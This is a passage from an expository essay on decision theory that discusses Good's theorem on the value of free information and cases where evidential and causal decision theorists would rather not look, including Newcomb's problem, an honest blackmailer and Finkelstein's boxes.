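It also matters when she pays to keep the box shut. If she paid before the predictor made his forecast, the payment would work like the contract to take one box, and both theories would favour it. They disagree only if she pays after he has finished.

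### Good's theorem

The philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should bother to make new observations. I. J. Good, a British statistician, replied in 1967 with a proof that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision. Savage had already published a version of the proof, and Frank Ramsey had left another in a manuscript that was not published until 1990. Skyrms concludes in *The Value of Knowledge* that anyone with coherent credences must believe that knowledge is valuable.

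Ahmed and Salow explain the theorem in *Don't Look Now* with a bet on a racehorse. A woman can bet on the horse at even odds, winning or losing $1. She is 50% confident that it will win, so the bet's expected value is zero, the same as not betting. Suppose a tipster offers her a free forecast. She thinks he is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss, and that the horse has a 70% probability of winning if he forecasts a win and 30% if he forecasts a loss. She will bet only if he forecasts a win, so listening is worth 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3), or 20 cents. She expects to gain on average, though the tip may mislead her into losing her dollar.

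In general, let *p* range over the things she might learn and *h* over the possible states of the world, and let *a*(*h*) be the value of act *a* in state *h*. Good proved that

$$\sum_p Cr(p)\,\max_a \sum_h Cr(h \text{ given } p)\,a(h)\;\geq\;\max_a \sum_h Cr(h)\,a(h)$$

The left side is what she expects if she learns first and then does whatever looks best, and the right side is what she expects if she chooses now.

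The proof starts from the fact that, after learning something, she can still choose the act she would choose now. The act she does choose then will therefore look at least as good to her. Her possible later credences average out to her present ones, just as 0.7 and 0.3 average out to 0.5 for the horse. So the later values of the act she would choose now average out to its present value, and the values of the acts she would choose after learning average at least as much.

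"Free" here means that looking uses up no money, time or opportunity. Looking also must not affect anything the success of her acts depends on, and she must expect to revise her credences correctly and then maximize expected utility. Finally, whether she looks must not be evidence about the state of the world. Savage assumed this without writing it into his formal theory, as Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023) points out in *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism*.

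Newcomb's problem violates this last assumption. An evidentialist is 1% confident that the box is full if she looks and 99% confident if she doesn't. Good's proof uses a single set of present credences to compare learning with not learning, but *V* uses a different set for each. The credences she might have after looking average out to her present credence given that she looks, which is 1%, but if she leaves the box shut she will act on a credence of 99%. Adams and Rosenkrantz noticed in 1980 that free information can be unwelcome in this way under evidential decision theory, and Skyrms, Arntzenius and Wells have since given versions of the argument.

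Some causalists take this as a reason to prefer their theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Nielsen's 2024 paper *Only CDT Values Knowledge* showed that only causal decision theory (CDT) respects the value of information. How much this should worry an evidentialist depends on why she thought free information was valuable. If her reason was Good's proof, she can reply that its assumptions don't hold here, and that she still welcomes information whenever they do.

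### Two other reasons not to look

Arif Ahmed and Bernhard Salow criticize Good's theorem by arguing that, even in ordinary decisions, "look before you leap" depends on assumptions that people can reasonably question. Ahmed is an evidentialist, but they don't discuss Newcomb's problem or evidential decision theory in their criticism.

The first example is a clock with no markings and a single hand, which can point in any of 60 directions. You can tell the direction at a glance only to within one place, so if the hand is at 52, you learn that it is at 51, 52 or 53. You can buy a bet that the hand is at an odd number or a bet that it is at an even number. Each costs 60 cents and pays $1 if you win. Before looking, you are 50% confident of each and should buy neither. But if you look when the hand is at 52, two of the three possible numbers are odd, so you become 67% confident that the number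 is odd, buy that bet and lose. If the hand is at an odd number, you buy the bet on even and lose. You are therefore sure to lose 60 cents if you look.

Ahmed and Salow argue that even if you know all this, you can't work out where the hand is, because the glance is too blurry for you to know which three positions it has left open. If you knew they were 51, 52 and 53, you could infer that the hand was at 52, the only position that leaves exactly those three open. They also describe a version in which you couldn't correct for the bias by betting against your inclination. You get a slightly longer look when the number is odd, long enough to see exactly where the hand is but not long enough to notice the extra time. After looking, you will always bet on odd and be right half the time, for an average loss of 10 cents.

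Good's proof assumes that the things you might learn exclude one another, but they overlap on this account of blurry vision. The example works only if the blur is fairly even. If a glance at 52 made you 80% confident of 52 and 10% confident of each neighbour, you would buy the winning bet, and looking would be a good idea.

The second example uses a puzzle by the French economist Maurice Allais. Someone draws one of 100 tickets, and the prizes are in millions of dollars.

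| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gamble B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gamble C | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Gamble D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people prefer A to B, but prefer D, a certain million, to C. Now suppose they can find out for free whether the ticket is one of the first 11. If it is, A is the same as C and B is the same as D, so anyone who then prefers A to B must also prefer C to D. If it isn't, the two options in each pair are equally good. So in at least one of the two choices, the information could lead them to take the gamble they now reject and could never improve their choice by their present standards, which is why they would rather not know. These preferences break the sure-thing principle, which Good's proof requires, but some decision theorists think they are reasonable.

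Ahmed and Salow propose a safer principle called Conditionality. Under this principle, a rational person will make her act depend on the answer to any question if she can do so for free. "Depend" includes doing the same thing whatever the answer is, so having the option can't make her worse off. Learning the answer before acting is often a way to do this, but it doesn't always lead to the pattern of acts she would have chosen.

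An evidentialist can use this distinction. If a machine could look inside the opaque box and then follow her instructions, she would have no reason to refuse it, because she could instruct it to take one box whatever it finds. But if she looks herself, she will take both boxes whatever she finds, which she would never have instructed the machine to do. Her only reason not to look is that she can't hold herself to her earlier plan.

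This makes her position easier to understand but doesn't fully justify it. She has no reason to doubt what she would see in an open box, and she may have no unusual attitude to risk. She still avoids the information because looking would be a bad sign.

### An honest blackmailer

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares describe a case in which an evidentialist pays after the news has arrived. A woman has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay if he sent her a letter demanding $1,000. He sends the letter only if either the house is free of termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't. She receives the letter, which explains all this.

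If he is never wrong, paying means that she has no termites and loses only $1,000. Refusing means that she has termites and loses $1,000,000. An evidentialist therefore pays. The tickle defence doesn't help her to refuse, because the letter is true whatever she knows about her own motives. A causalist who is *t* confident that the house has termites compares

$$U(\text{pay}) = -1{,}000{,}000\,t - 1{,}000$$

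$$U(\text{refuse}) = -1{,}000{,}000\,t$$

and refuses, since paying a blackmailer doesn't kill termites.

To see what a policy of paying would achieve, imagine that the rumour reaches 10,000 homeowners and is true of 100 of them.

| | All of them would pay | All of them would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Houses with termites | 100 | 100 |
| Who gets a letter | The 9,900 owners without termites | The 100 owners with termites |
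| Total paid to the blackmailer | $9,900,000 | $0 |

If an owner would pay the $1,000, getting a letter means the house has no termites, and getting none means it does. If the owner would refuse, a letter means the house has termites. Being willing to pay costs an average of $990 per owner and doesn't save any houses. Levinstein and Soares get a difference of $1,000 because they count the payment even when a willing payer gets no letter, but this doesn't affect their conclusion.

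An evidentialist can accept the table's figures. Before any letter arrives, her policy is no evidence about termites, so a policy of refusing has a news value of −$10,000 and a policy of paying has −$10,990. She would spend up to $990 to commit to refusing, perhaps by having a neighbour burn the blackmailer's letters unread. Avoiding information would then be sensible by causal standards too, since it would stop her from sending him money. But if she has no such arrangement and reads the letter, she pays.

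Causalists do something that looks similarly foolish in Newcomb's problem. They would pay a great deal to become one-boxers before the prediction, but if they haven't done so, they take both boxes. Each theory can recommend an act that its followers would earlier have paid to prevent.

The evidentialist can also point out that among people who have received a letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. She defends taking one box with the same kind of comparison, between people who had the same evidence when they chose. A causalist will answer that only people with sound houses have the chance to lose just $1,000 by paying. Levinstein and Soares expect that some readers will still be tempted to pay.

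Under their own functional decision theory, the woman should refuse to pay, but she should also take one box in Newcomb's problem. They think the result of her way of deciding affects both the blackmailer's letter and the predictor's forecast, but not the termites. So someone can think it foolish to pay the blackmailer without being a causalist, but she then has to explain why a forecast should depend on her present way of deciding if the dependence isn't causal.

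### When a causalist would rather not look

Causalists sometimes avoid free information too. Patrick Maher described such a case in 1990, and Dziurosz-Serafinowicz gives a simplified version. Professor Finkelstein has put a quarter in a black box and another in a white box. A woman can bet that the quarter in the black box is heads up. If she is right, she gets both coins, and if she is wrong, she pays $1. She may look in the white box first. Finkelstein placed the black box's quarter heads up if he had predicted that she would look, and tails up if he hadn't.

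In Dziurosz-Serafinowicz's version, he is right 60% of the time, but the problem is easier to see if he is right 90% of the time and the coin in the white box reveals nothing about the other coin. The woman starts out equally likely to look or not, so her credence in heads is 0.5. If she looks, her credence will rise to 0.9 and she will bet, but if she doesn't, it will fall to 0.1 and she won't.

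An evidentialist expects to win an average of 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = 35 cents if she looks and nothing if she doesn't, so she looks. A causalist foresees that looking would lead her to bet, and she values that bet using her present credence of 0.5, which makes it worth 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 100 = −25 cents. She would pay up to 25 cents not to look, even though nine in ten of the people who look win their bets.

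So causalists don't always welcome free information. According to Dziurosz-Serafinowicz, they do whenever looking isn't itself a sign of anything they can't influence. When it is a sign, a person who follows either theory may want to keep the information from her later self. The evidentialist with the opaque box knows that after looking she will stop treating her choice as evidence. The causalist with the white box refuses in advance to treat looking as evidence, but knows she will do so once she has looked.

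This weakens the charge against evidentialists considerably, because they aren't the only ones who avoid free information, and avoiding it isn't always a way of hiding from the truth. The remaining complaint is that an evidentialist will give up $979,000 to keep a box shut when its contents can no longer change. Whether that is a waste depends on whether good news about the box is a reason to act. Someone who already accepts that it is has no new reason to change her mind.

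Dziurosz-Serafinowicz suggests that causalists can do better by refusing to choose acts that aren't ratifiable. He shows that, under plausible assumptions, looking at free evidence is always ratifiable when the alternative is not looking. In Finkelstein's experiment, a woman who supposes that she looks is 90% confident of heads, so looking is worth 35 cents and not looking is worth nothing. But not looking is also ratifiable. If she supposes that she doesn't look, she is only 10% confident of heads, and the bet she would make if she looked is worth −85 cents. So she may look, but ratifiability gives her no reason to. A causalist who breaks the tie with Gallow and Barnett's rule should leave the white box shut, because not looking has a degree of ratifiability of 85 and looking has only 35.
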